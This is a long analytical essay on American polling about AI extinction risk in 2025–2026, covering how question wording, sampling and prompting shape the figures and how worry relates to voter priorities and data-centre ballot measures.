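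In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the people in charge rather than the timetable. He observes that Amodei is very concerned about the danger but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Amodei's plan for legislation in November partly met this objection, but until Congress passes something like it, Anthropic admits its evaluators voluntarily.

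### Why almost any message sounds suspicious

The companies also have to explain all this to people who mostly distrust them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts a mid-career manager, who uses AI as a search engine and to write better emails, with an Anthropic employee who spends all day watching unreleased models improve. If the company tells the manager that today's AI will transform her life, her own experience gives her little reason to believe it. Telling her that future AI will be far more powerful makes her ask why anyone is racing to build it. When executives warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, critics take the warnings as either hypocrisy or marketing.

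Critics are just as dismissive of calls for restraint. When Altman asked for limits on superintelligence, Landymore wrote that the headline could have come from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*, and added, "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The education writer Stephen Downes read the same OpenAI post as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

A company that believed in the danger and kept quiet would deserve even less trust. But an honest company and a cynical one could give the same warning, and the public has no way to tell which it is hearing. Axios points out that the companies work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, so they are often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see.

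Disclosures are more persuasive when they put the company at a disadvantage and outsiders can check them. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked OpenAI for sharing them "at a real cost to itself". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has often criticised the company, also thanked it. But most people, unlike Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo, don't know what a loss curve is and would need someone independent of the companies to tell them whether it means anything.

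## How many people are worried, and how much depends on the question

Between October 2025 and September 2026, four pollsters asked Americans whether AI might end humanity. The share who gave a worried answer ranged from 27% to 73%.

The highest figure comes from a Quinnipiac University poll released on 30 September 2026. Public First's survey for Politico, taken earlier that month, comes to 63% on the breakdown in The Express Tribune. The figure was 53% in a Yahoo and YouGov survey covered in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill all humans'*. The lowest figure comes from a poll by the online magazine The Argument, reported in its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. In the table, quotation marks show exact wording, and the rest is paraphrase.

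| Poll | Date | Respondents | Question | Worried answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults, by telephone | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned (73%) |
| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults, online | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate (63%) |
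| Yahoo and YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults, online | How likely is it that "AI will destroy humanity"? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |

The four pollsters asked different questions of different groups, and changes in opinion can't explain most of the spread in their results. The Argument polled seven months after Yahoo and found about half as many worried people, so fear would have had to halve by June and then more than double by September. Some of the September increase may be real, because Public First polled within a week of Coxon's resignation and Quinnipiac's poll came out later that month.

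News outlets then changed the results slightly further. The Express Tribune and Landymore both gave the Politico figure as about two thirds, although 17, 20 and 26 add up to 63. Landymore's headline called the majority "terrified", but 26 of those 63 points came from people who chose "moderate", the mildest answer that counted. Only 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, and 22% thought it very small or non-existent. The Argument's title understates what voters said. It refers to voters who think AI "could" end humanity and don't rank it among their top issues, but those voters had called extinction likely. Many more people presumably think it could happen.

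### Possible, likely or worrying

Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can truthfully say both that she is very concerned about it and that it is unlikely. She would count as worried in Quinnipiac's poll but not in The Argument's. Quinnipiac's wording also makes a worried answer easier because the question is about what future systems "could potentially" do, and about a threat to human survival, which humanity might get through.

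Even the word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that ran its own polls on AI in 2023, pointed out that people might use it to report how probable they think extinction is, how bad it would be, how anxious they feel about it, or some mix of these. Nearly everyone would find extinction very bad, so a respondent who uses the word to mean how bad it would be could say she is very concerned even if she thinks there is almost no chance of it happening.

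Pollsters can get round the ambiguity by asking for a number. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then adjusted the results to match the population. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common was about 1%. Around 13% of people would have answered exactly zero. A newspaper could therefore have accurately reported that Americans put the chance of extinction at 26% on average, that half put it at 15% or less, or that about 87% did not rule it out.

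Suppose ten people put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 90%. Their average estimate is about 24%. Nine of them think AI could cause extinction, but only two think it more likely than not. Depending on the question, a pollster could report that anywhere from 20% to 90% of the same group believes in the danger.

People's answers also depend on the period they have in mind. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 9% of US adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. A YouGov poll from the same month gave no time frame, and 44% called extinction likely. This difference probably explains part of the gap, but the two organisations also offered different answer choices. None of the four questions in the table has a time frame, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next decade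 and others of the next thousand years.

The hardest gap to explain is between Yahoo's 53% and The Argument's 27%, because both polls asked what was likely. Yahoo's figure includes everyone who chose "somewhat likely", which some people may use for a chance of one in five. Some of the Yahoo respondents' other answers are also hard to reconcile. According to Android Central, 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become "so intellectually advanced that humans won't be able to control it". These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents must have called both outcomes likely.

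Holding both views is just about defensible if someone thinks each has a fair chance of coming true. It seems more likely that many respondents agreed with each statement as they read it, without comparing it with the others. If so, the 53% includes people who found the idea of AI destroying humanity plausible when they read it but would not have predicted it themselves.

### Question order and leading questions

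Earlier questions in a poll can also influence answers. YouGov tested this in April 2023, after a poll of 20,810 US adults found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Just before that question, respondents had answered one about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and another about a pause in AI development, which mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". Those questions could easily have influenced their answers.

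YouGov asked again on 7–11 April, polling 1,000 adult citizens. It dropped the question about intelligence and moved the one about a pause to after the questions on extinction. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, so that AI did not come up immediately. Respondents then considered AI alongside eight other possible causes. They could also say that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and 10% did.

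The result was 46% again, with 18% very concerned, down from 19%, and 28% somewhat concerned, up from 27%. The margin of error was about three points, so the changes to the survey could still have had a small effect, but the parts that were changed clearly had not produced the original figure. YouGov also tried three wordings of its question about a pause on randomly chosen groups, and support ranged only from 57% to 61%.

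The list of causes put the 46% in context. AI came fifth of the nine:

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned, April 2023 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| An act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| A global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

This ranking dates from a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and AI might well rank higher now. The bottom row still helps in judging newer polls. If a quarter of Americans say they are concerned about aliens wiping out humanity, a pollster can find a sizeable worried minority for almost any danger on a list. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine dangers.

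The same survey also contains good evidence that naming a danger brings out concern. Before YouGov mentioned any cause, 43% said they were concerned about the end of the human race. When asked about specific causes, 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end it, although anyone who fears that must also fear the end of the human race in general. At least 23% of respondents therefore became concerned about extinction only once a specific cause was named. YouGov's rerun could not remove this effect from the figure for AI, because both versions of the poll named AI.

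In the rerun, 46% were concerned about extinction from AI and 44% called it likely, so changing the word made almost no difference. Many respondents may not separate the two ideas, and may answer either question out of a general unease about AI. The difference between "concerned" and "likely" therefore can't by itself explain the gap between 73% and 27%.

Concern has not risen steadily since then. By late 2024, the share concerned about AI ending the human race had fallen to 36% in a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults (MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*). In February and March 2026, 41% told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but the question didn't specify which technology (YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*). By September, concern about AI was well above its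 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

Campaign groups have more reason than most pollsters to choose a question that will produce a high percentage. The *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), which the Bullfinch Group carried out that September for the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years. The question gave examples, including developing biological and nuclear weapons and blackmailing users. Of those surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure.

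That is the same 63% as in the Politico poll, but this question was much easier to agree with. Respondents only had to say whether AI could be dangerous, and a single case of blackmail would be enough to make "yes" the right answer. Anyone who saw both figures in headlines could easily think they confirmed each other.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the open letters for a pause and against superintelligence, published another such poll in October 2025. Half of Americans thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. "Significant harm" includes harms far less severe than extinction, and the condition about safeguards removes the main reason to disagree. Amodei and LeCun could probably both accept the claim, though they disagree about most other questions concerning the danger.

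Respondents to campaign groups' polls did give the answers reported, and anyone can read the questions. But readers should check what people agreed to before repeating the number.

The way a poll describes AI can also influence the answers. In early 2023, Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and 9% of respondents expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a question without that phrase, and 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might make people imagine a hostile machine, but its own question also offered more answer choices. Including a neutral definition seems to matter less. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a pilot survey on 1,300 Americans with and without a definition of AI, and got similar answers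 to the questions that followed.

### Who answers

A poll can ask a fair question and still mislead if the people who answer it differ from everyone else. Quinnipiac uses a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Its interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys. It weights their answers so that the group resembles the population in age, education, past votes and other characteristics. But weighting can't correct for a difference that nobody has measured, such as an unusual interest in technology.

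*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), by the founder of the research site Our World in Data, compares five surveys from 2026 by the Pew Research Center, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. All five used probability samples and asked about AI in general rather than extinction. Each found more Americans negative than positive about AI.

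The apparent size of the majority depended on the answers offered. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer, equally concerned and excited. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. The negative share is almost the same in both polls, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. The questions differ in other ways, but a middle answer seems to attract mostly people who would otherwise have been positive. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

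Roser left out opt-in polls because they can be very inaccurate. In one such poll, the share of under-30s in the United States who agreed with a statement calling the Holocaust a myth was 20%. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel and got 3%. Some people on opt-in panels rush through surveys to collect the payment, and if they tend to agree with whatever they see, they inflate the apparent share of people who hold any rare belief.

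Suppose that carelessness explains the whole of that difference, and that careless respondents agree with everything. Then 17.5% of the sample would have to be careless to turn 3% into 20%. The effect of the same 17.5% on other results depends on how common the view really is:

| True share who agree | Share the poll would find |
|---|---|
| 3% | 20% |
| 27% | 40% |
| 73% | 78% |

This is an extreme case, and pollsters try to remove careless respondents. But it shows that bad data can make a fringe view look several times more common than it is while barely changing the figure for a majority view. The claim that 17% of Americans think it "almost certain" that AI could destroy humanity is therefore more vulnerable to this problem than the claim that most Americans see some risk.

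Sampling does not explain why the headline figures are so high, because the highest of the four comes from Quinnipiac's probability sample. If opt-in panels were creating the worry, Quinnipiac should have found less of it than Yahoo and YouGov did. But the comparison is imperfect, because Quinnipiac also used the mildest wording and polled after the alarm. A pollster could test this by putting the same question to both kinds of sample in the same week. Even with random dialling, many people don't answer calls from strangers, and those who do may not be typical.

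### Asking without mentioning AI

All the polls described so far used prompted questions, which name the danger and ask for a reaction. An open question lets people answer in their own words. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of existential risk, has asked one five times since December 2022. Participants list three events that they believe "could potentially cause human extinction within the next 100 years", in order of probability. The Observatory counts a person as aware of the risk from AI if AI appears anywhere on the list. "Robots" and "computers" count as AI, but "technology" does not.

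Each wave had about 300 participants, all adults living in the United States, whom the Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For a random sample of *n* people of whom a share *p* gave a particular answer, pollsters calculate the margin of error as:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If pollsters repeated a survey many times, the true figure would lie within this margin of the result about 95% of the time. With 300 people in each wave, the formula gives:

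| Wave | Listed AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 points |

The last rise, from 24% to 34%, means that about 102 people listed AI in August, compared with 72 in December. To test whether chance could explain it, assume that awareness had not changed. The best estimate of the true share in both waves would then be 29%, and the standard error of the difference between them would be:

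√(0.29 × 0.71 × (1/300 + 1/300)) = 3.7 points

The 10-point rise is statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 1,000. Its size is much less certain, and the data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from about 3 to 17 points.

The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness has been rising faster than in the previous two years. It rose by 1.25 points a month between December and August, compared with 0.45 points a month over the 20 months before. But a similar test on those two rates gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the apparent acceleration could easily be due to chance. The small rise from April 2023 to April 2024 could also be due to chance.

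Both the margin of error and the test assume a random sample, but Prolific's users are not a random sample of Americans. They chose to join a website where they answer questions on a screen, and they may know more about AI than other Americans, which would make every figure in the series too high. If the bias stayed the same from wave to wave, the trend could still be right, but the mix of people on Prolific may have changed since 2022. Some participants may also have started giving such questions to a chatbot, which would probably list AI.

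The calculations also don't account for careless answers or for judgements about what counts. The Observatory admits that some participants don't take all its questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other. In its post on the results, it warns that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself.

An open question can understate worry as well. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might write "pandemic", and the Observatory would count her as unaware. Someone else might fear AI a good deal but think of nuclear war, climate change and an asteroid first. On the other hand, participants have to list three causes even if they think extinction almost impossible, so a person who puts AI third may give it a tiny chance. The series shows whether AI comes to mind when people think about extinction, but shows little about how worried they are.

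This may be why awareness in the Observatory's series has not moved in step with the prompted polls. The share of people concerned in YouGov's surveys fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024. Awareness rose slightly between April 2023 and April 2024, and by December 2025 it was double its 2023 level. More people seem to have learned that AI is counted among extinction risks, even while fewer said they were concerned about it.

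By August 2026, about a third of the participants listed AI without prompting. A month or so later, 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents said they were concerned when an interviewer raised the subject. The people and methods differed, and September's alarm came in between, so the gap between the two figures doesn't precisely measure the effect of prompting. But it does suggest that much of the concern in prompted polls comes from people who would not have brought up AI themselves. Their concern may still be sincere, since people can care about something without thinking to list it.

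### Misuse or AI acting on its own

The 73% who told Quinnipiac they were concerned did not have to say what they thought would happen. In the same poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 12% had no opinion, and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm.

Most of Quinnipiac's respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, as people have with every powerful technology so far, than about AI itself. This counts against the idea that the public got its fears from films about killer robots. It also matters for AI companies, because solving alignment would leave the larger concern in place.

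A forced choice can make the smaller concern look weaker than it is, because someone who is terrified of both has to pick one and her fear of the other isn't recorded. When pollsters ask about AI's own actions separately, the figure is much higher than 33%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September 2026, reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's question also concerned harm to humanity in general, so the 52% may include people thinking of fraud and fake videos as well as engineered plagues.

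### Outside the United States

Nearly all these figures describe Americans, although most of the people an AI catastrophe would affect live elsewhere. Worry has also been rising in Britain, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September 2026 after a week of warnings about the technology. But AI's impact includes jobs and misinformation as well as extinction, so this finding is not directly comparable to Quinnipiac's 73%.

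Larger international surveys are older and used broader questions. In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria. The most common view was that AI could be good or bad for society, depending on what happens. They also cite the 2019 World Risk Poll, in which 41% of people expected AI to mostly help their country over the next 20 years and 30% expected it to mostly cause harm. People in Asia were more favourable than people in Western countries.

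That difference may not have lasted. All of these surveys came before ChatGPT, and Americans have become much more concerned since. Roser notes that in Pew's surveys, Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026. Opinion in India or South Korea could have changed just as much, or hardly at all.

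Comparing countries adds sources of error to the ones that affect American polls. Kelley and colleagues used online panels, which represent the general population fairly well where nearly everyone is online. In Brazil, India and Nigeria, the panels over-represented people in cities, and 70% of the Indian respondents were men. Respondents on Indian panels are also known in the polling industry for giving the answers they think researchers want, so Kelley and colleagues advised caution about the optimism they found in India.

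Translation is another difficulty. Kelley and colleagues consulted a specialist agency, cut down on hard-to-translate terms, and wrote guidelines for each question in each language. A survey on extinction would need at least as much care. If "somewhat concerned" becomes a slightly stronger phrase in Korean, fewer South Koreans will choose it, and they will seem calmer than they are. Wording changes that small have changed the results substantially even among English speakers.

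## Whether the worry changes priorities, policy views or behaviour

Most voters who expect AI to wipe out humanity don't treat it as one of their main political concerns. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI likely, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Of those who expected extinction, 93% left AI out of their top two (25% of all voters, out of the 27%).

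In the same figures, expecting extinction made little difference to whether voters named AI as a top issue. About 2% of voters both expected extinction and named AI, while another 4% named AI but did not think extinction likely. So about 7% of the voters who expected extinction named AI (2 of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 of 73). Because the figures are rounded and the groups are small, the true difference could be zero.

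The Argument's headline claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far. Respondents could choose only two issues, so a voter who would have put AI third, after the cost of living and healthcare, counts as not caring.

### Where AI ranks among voters' concerns

AI seems to be rising as an issue. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), from the polling group Navigator Research, reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September 2026, up from 7% the previous December. The cost of living was far ahead at 60%.

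Where AI ranked among voters' concerns by the midterm elections of 3 November depends on what pollsters asked. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cite polls from October, and *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares surveys of people who voted. Several pollsters asked about data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models, rather than about AI itself.

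| Poll (2026) | What respondents said | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Argument, May–June | AI is one of my two top issues | 6% | The Argument |
| Navigator Research, September | AI is a priority for the president and Congress | 16% | Boudreau |
| AP-NORC, October | AI is among the most important issues in my vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres are the most important issue facing the country | 3% | Reason |
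| TrueDot, October | Data centres are the most important issue in my vote | 3% | Lundry |
| NBC News exit poll, November | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in my vote | 56% | Lundry |

The 3% and the 56% can be reconciled because a respondent can name only one most important issue but can call any number of issues a major factor. In the same exit poll, 90% of respondents called government corruption a major factor, 89% the cost of living and 74% the war in Iran. Respondents to a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, could also pick several issues, and 85% picked the economy.

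An experiment in the TrueDot survey suggests that the 56% is also inflated. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, just 33% reported any influence. Many people will apparently say an issue influenced their vote unless a pollster first gives them the chance to say it didn't. OpenAI paid for this survey and presumably hoped to find that data centres mattered little, but NBC's October poll also found that 3% named them as the top issue.

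Other pollsters also found familiar issues at the top of voters' concerns. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026) reported that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The economy, healthcare and the Iran war led Gallup's list in Saad (2026), *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*.

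### Slow down or stop?

Far more people want AI development to slow down than treat the issue as a priority. Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026 which of four things American AI companies should do. Of these, 47% said the companies should slow down, and another 30% said they should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll published in October, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow.

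The mid-September Politico poll seems to point the other way, with 48% agreeing that AI was already good enough and that companies should pause development, and 31% wanting them to carry on (SmarterArticles). But as news outlets reported the question, it offered no option in between, so anyone who wanted a slowdown had to choose one of the two or neither. If the 30% who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would all have chosen Politico's pause, and the remaining 18 points came from people who preferred a slowdown, then 38% of that group (18 of 47) settled for a pause.

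In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, support for a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems depended heavily on the alternative. Only 21% of voters chose the ban over guardrails, but voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17% (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). At least 42% of voters would therefore back the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. The Institute interprets the 63% as a rejection of having no rules more than a call for prohibition, which seems right.

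People also have reasons to prefer slowing down to stopping. Many expect AI to advance science, which stopping would put at risk. Slowing down appears to put less at risk, partly because nobody has said how much slower development would be. Anthropic's 14-day wait and a ten-year delay would both count as slowing down, so Amodei and his critics can each claim the 47% as supporters. Even "stop" is vague in Quinnipiac's wording, because a stop until evaluators can judge a system's safety might last a month or forever.

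Support for standards is firmer. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. That question mentions a drawback, which many questions about regulation leave out. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives the same share for protecting American workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, President Trump's main argument against a slowdown, so it does not appear to be most people's priority.

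These views don't depend much on how worried people are. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 77% of the youngest group wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control of AI, close to the 84% of all voters who did. In the Politico poll, people who shared a fear also disagreed about what to do. Landymore reports that 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but they were almost evenly split between a pause (44%) and carrying on (40%). Among Harris voters, 70% saw that risk, and they favoured a pause by 58% to 28%.

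### Chatbots, marches and ballots

Many people who worry about AI still use it. In Navigator's September poll, 55% of Americans said they used AI tools at least once a week, including 19% who used them several times a day. (The summary at the top of Navigator's release wrongly says that a majority use AI daily.) If Navigator and Quinnipiac measured the same population accurately, at least 28% of Americans both use AI every week and are concerned that it could threaten human survival.

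The blog SmarterArticles treats this as a sign that the belief has little influence on people. But most of the fear concerns systems that nobody has built yet, and one person who stops using a chatbot makes extinction no less likely. Similarly, someone who fears climate change may still drive to work. Heavy users and worried people are also partly different groups. Three quarters of Americans aged 18 to 34 use AI weekly, for example, and younger adults view it more favourably than older ones.

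Low turnout at protests is better evidence, because marching takes effort and its only purpose is to influence others. On 28 February 2026, about 300 people marched through King's Cross in London, past the offices of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which organised the march with Pull The Plug, called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, said each of its protests had been bigger than the last.

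Three hundred marchers is a tiny turnout for a city of nine million. But the march was months before the rogue-agent disclosures and Coxon's resignation, and the surveys that found majorities worried about extinction were American. SmarterArticles also points out that AI was not among the 16 worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, but a list that leaves AI out can't show whether people worry about it.

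American voters overwhelmingly backed local restrictions on data centres in November. Lundry counted 47 measures in ten states, and supporters of restrictions won 46, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. Reason counted 41 measures, of which supporters lost two. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centres. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and about 80% of voters chose to overturn the rezoning, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer.

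These votes show that people will act against AI projects, but mostly for reasons other than extinction. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centres, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% harms from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. Navigator's respondents also put energy costs first (44%), followed by water (38%). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds land use and local control. Pollution and other environmental damage probably mattered too. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact in September, up from 41% a year earlier.

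The location and timing of opposition to data centres also suggest that fear of extinction is not the main reason for it. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Someone who feared extinction would have little reason to draw that distinction, because a dangerous model would threaten her wherever a company trained it. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that seven in ten Americans already opposed a local AI data centre in May, before the September warnings, and Quinnipiac's figure in late September was 72%.

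Still, concerns about bills and water may not fully explain opposition to data centres. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between banning data centres locally and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, and 57% chose the ban. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems had to meet safety and transparency rules, with protections for workers and against extreme risks. None of these conditions would lower electricity bills, so some voters may have cared about AI itself, though others may have just found the second offer more reasonable.

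The effect on elections for higher office is harder to judge. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that the Democrats who ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken a hard line on data centres. But Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. Reason calls the midterms a data-centre election and Lundry calls them an affordability election, but both trace much of the anger to prices.

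### Why so little follows from the worry

Many people feel they can do nothing about AI. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for AI safety, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland). *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that respondents saw AI as something that happens to them. Few American voters think one party would handle AI better than the other, so they also have little chance to express a view on it through their choice of party. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centres themselves.

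The ballot measures fit the powerlessness explanation, since people acted once they had something specific to vote on, and no ballot offered a measure on superintelligence. But powerlessness explains inaction better than it explains why people give AI low priority. One voter has no more control over inflation or a war in Iran than over AI, yet voters often name inflation and war as important.

Trippenbach and colleagues put more weight on the fear of death. They draw on terror management theory, in which people reminded of their own mortality protect themselves from the anxiety by minimising, avoiding or rejecting the reminder. On this account, a message such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention but quickly lose it. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

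Their evidence for the role of death is weak. They acknowledge that they took the theory from research on other subjects and have no experiment showing that it applies to AI. They asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and extinction came last of six themes. That result shows which messages people preferred, but not why, or whether they would have signed anything. People who found extinction implausible or remote would also have ranked it last.

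Some of their findings count against the theory. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about extinction, although both concern mass death. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low for years, while searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself. If people were avoiding thoughts of death, they should have avoided that story too. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that any parent can imagine losing a child in this way. That is plausible, but it attributes the difference to personal relevance, so fear of death adds little to the explanation.

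A simpler explanation is that voters may think extinction is far off. The Argument's question had no deadline, so a voter could think extinction likely within 500 years and sensibly care more about her rent. Even a 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century comes to about 0.1% a year. When Rethink Priorities set deadlines in 2023, far fewer people thought extinction likely within 10 years than within 50. But a voter who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade doesn't have that reason for ranking AI below the price of food.

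The belief may also be shallow. Voters who said extinction was likely named AI about as often as other voters did, but they should have named it much more often if they had taken that risk into account when thinking about the future. Many had probably never considered the question until a pollster asked it, and some would have given a different answer the next day. Shallow belief and distance in time seem to explain more of the gap than fear of death does, though no poll has measured how much each contributes.

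Shallow beliefs can become important quickly. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger stays "theoretical" for voters until they see AI affecting their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. In a small parallel, voters in The Argument's poll opposed banning automation in most industries but supported a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

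The comparison with abortion works for harms that voters can see and respond to at the next election, such as mass unemployment or a serious cyberattack, but not for extinction, which would leave no voters to respond. Until some lesser disaster makes AI a priority, politicians can ignore the large majorities for slower development and independent standards with little political risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect lobbyists and officials to decide the outcome instead.

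## What makes people more or less worried

If many people's beliefs about AI are shallow, events and arguments should change them easily. Worried people tend to say they are reacting to what AI has done. Critics say the worried fear what they don't understand, or repeat what leaders on their side tell them.

Few studies can separate these explanations, because most of the evidence about worry over AI comes from before-and-after comparisons and correlations. A before-and-after comparison shows that opinion changed, but not which event in between changed it. A correlation, such as a link between using AI and liking it, doesn't show which came first. In an experiment, researchers decide at random who sees a message, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the message or chance.

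### Before and after September 2026

The first polls after the September alarm seem to conflict. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a poll that began ten days after Coxon resigned. But later that month, Quinnipiac University found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, down from 55% in March.

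Both can be true, partly because the questions differ. Someone who finds a chatbot useful at work but thinks superintelligence might kill everyone could call AI's risks very serious and still expect more good than harm in her daily life. Someone who expected more harm than good in March because of deepfakes would give the same answer in September, even if she had by then also begun to fear extinction.

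Sampling error also leaves room for a real change. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 adults in March, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. The September poll of 1,202 adults probably had one of about 3.6. The margin for the difference between the two is:

√(3.3² + 3.6²) = 4.9 points

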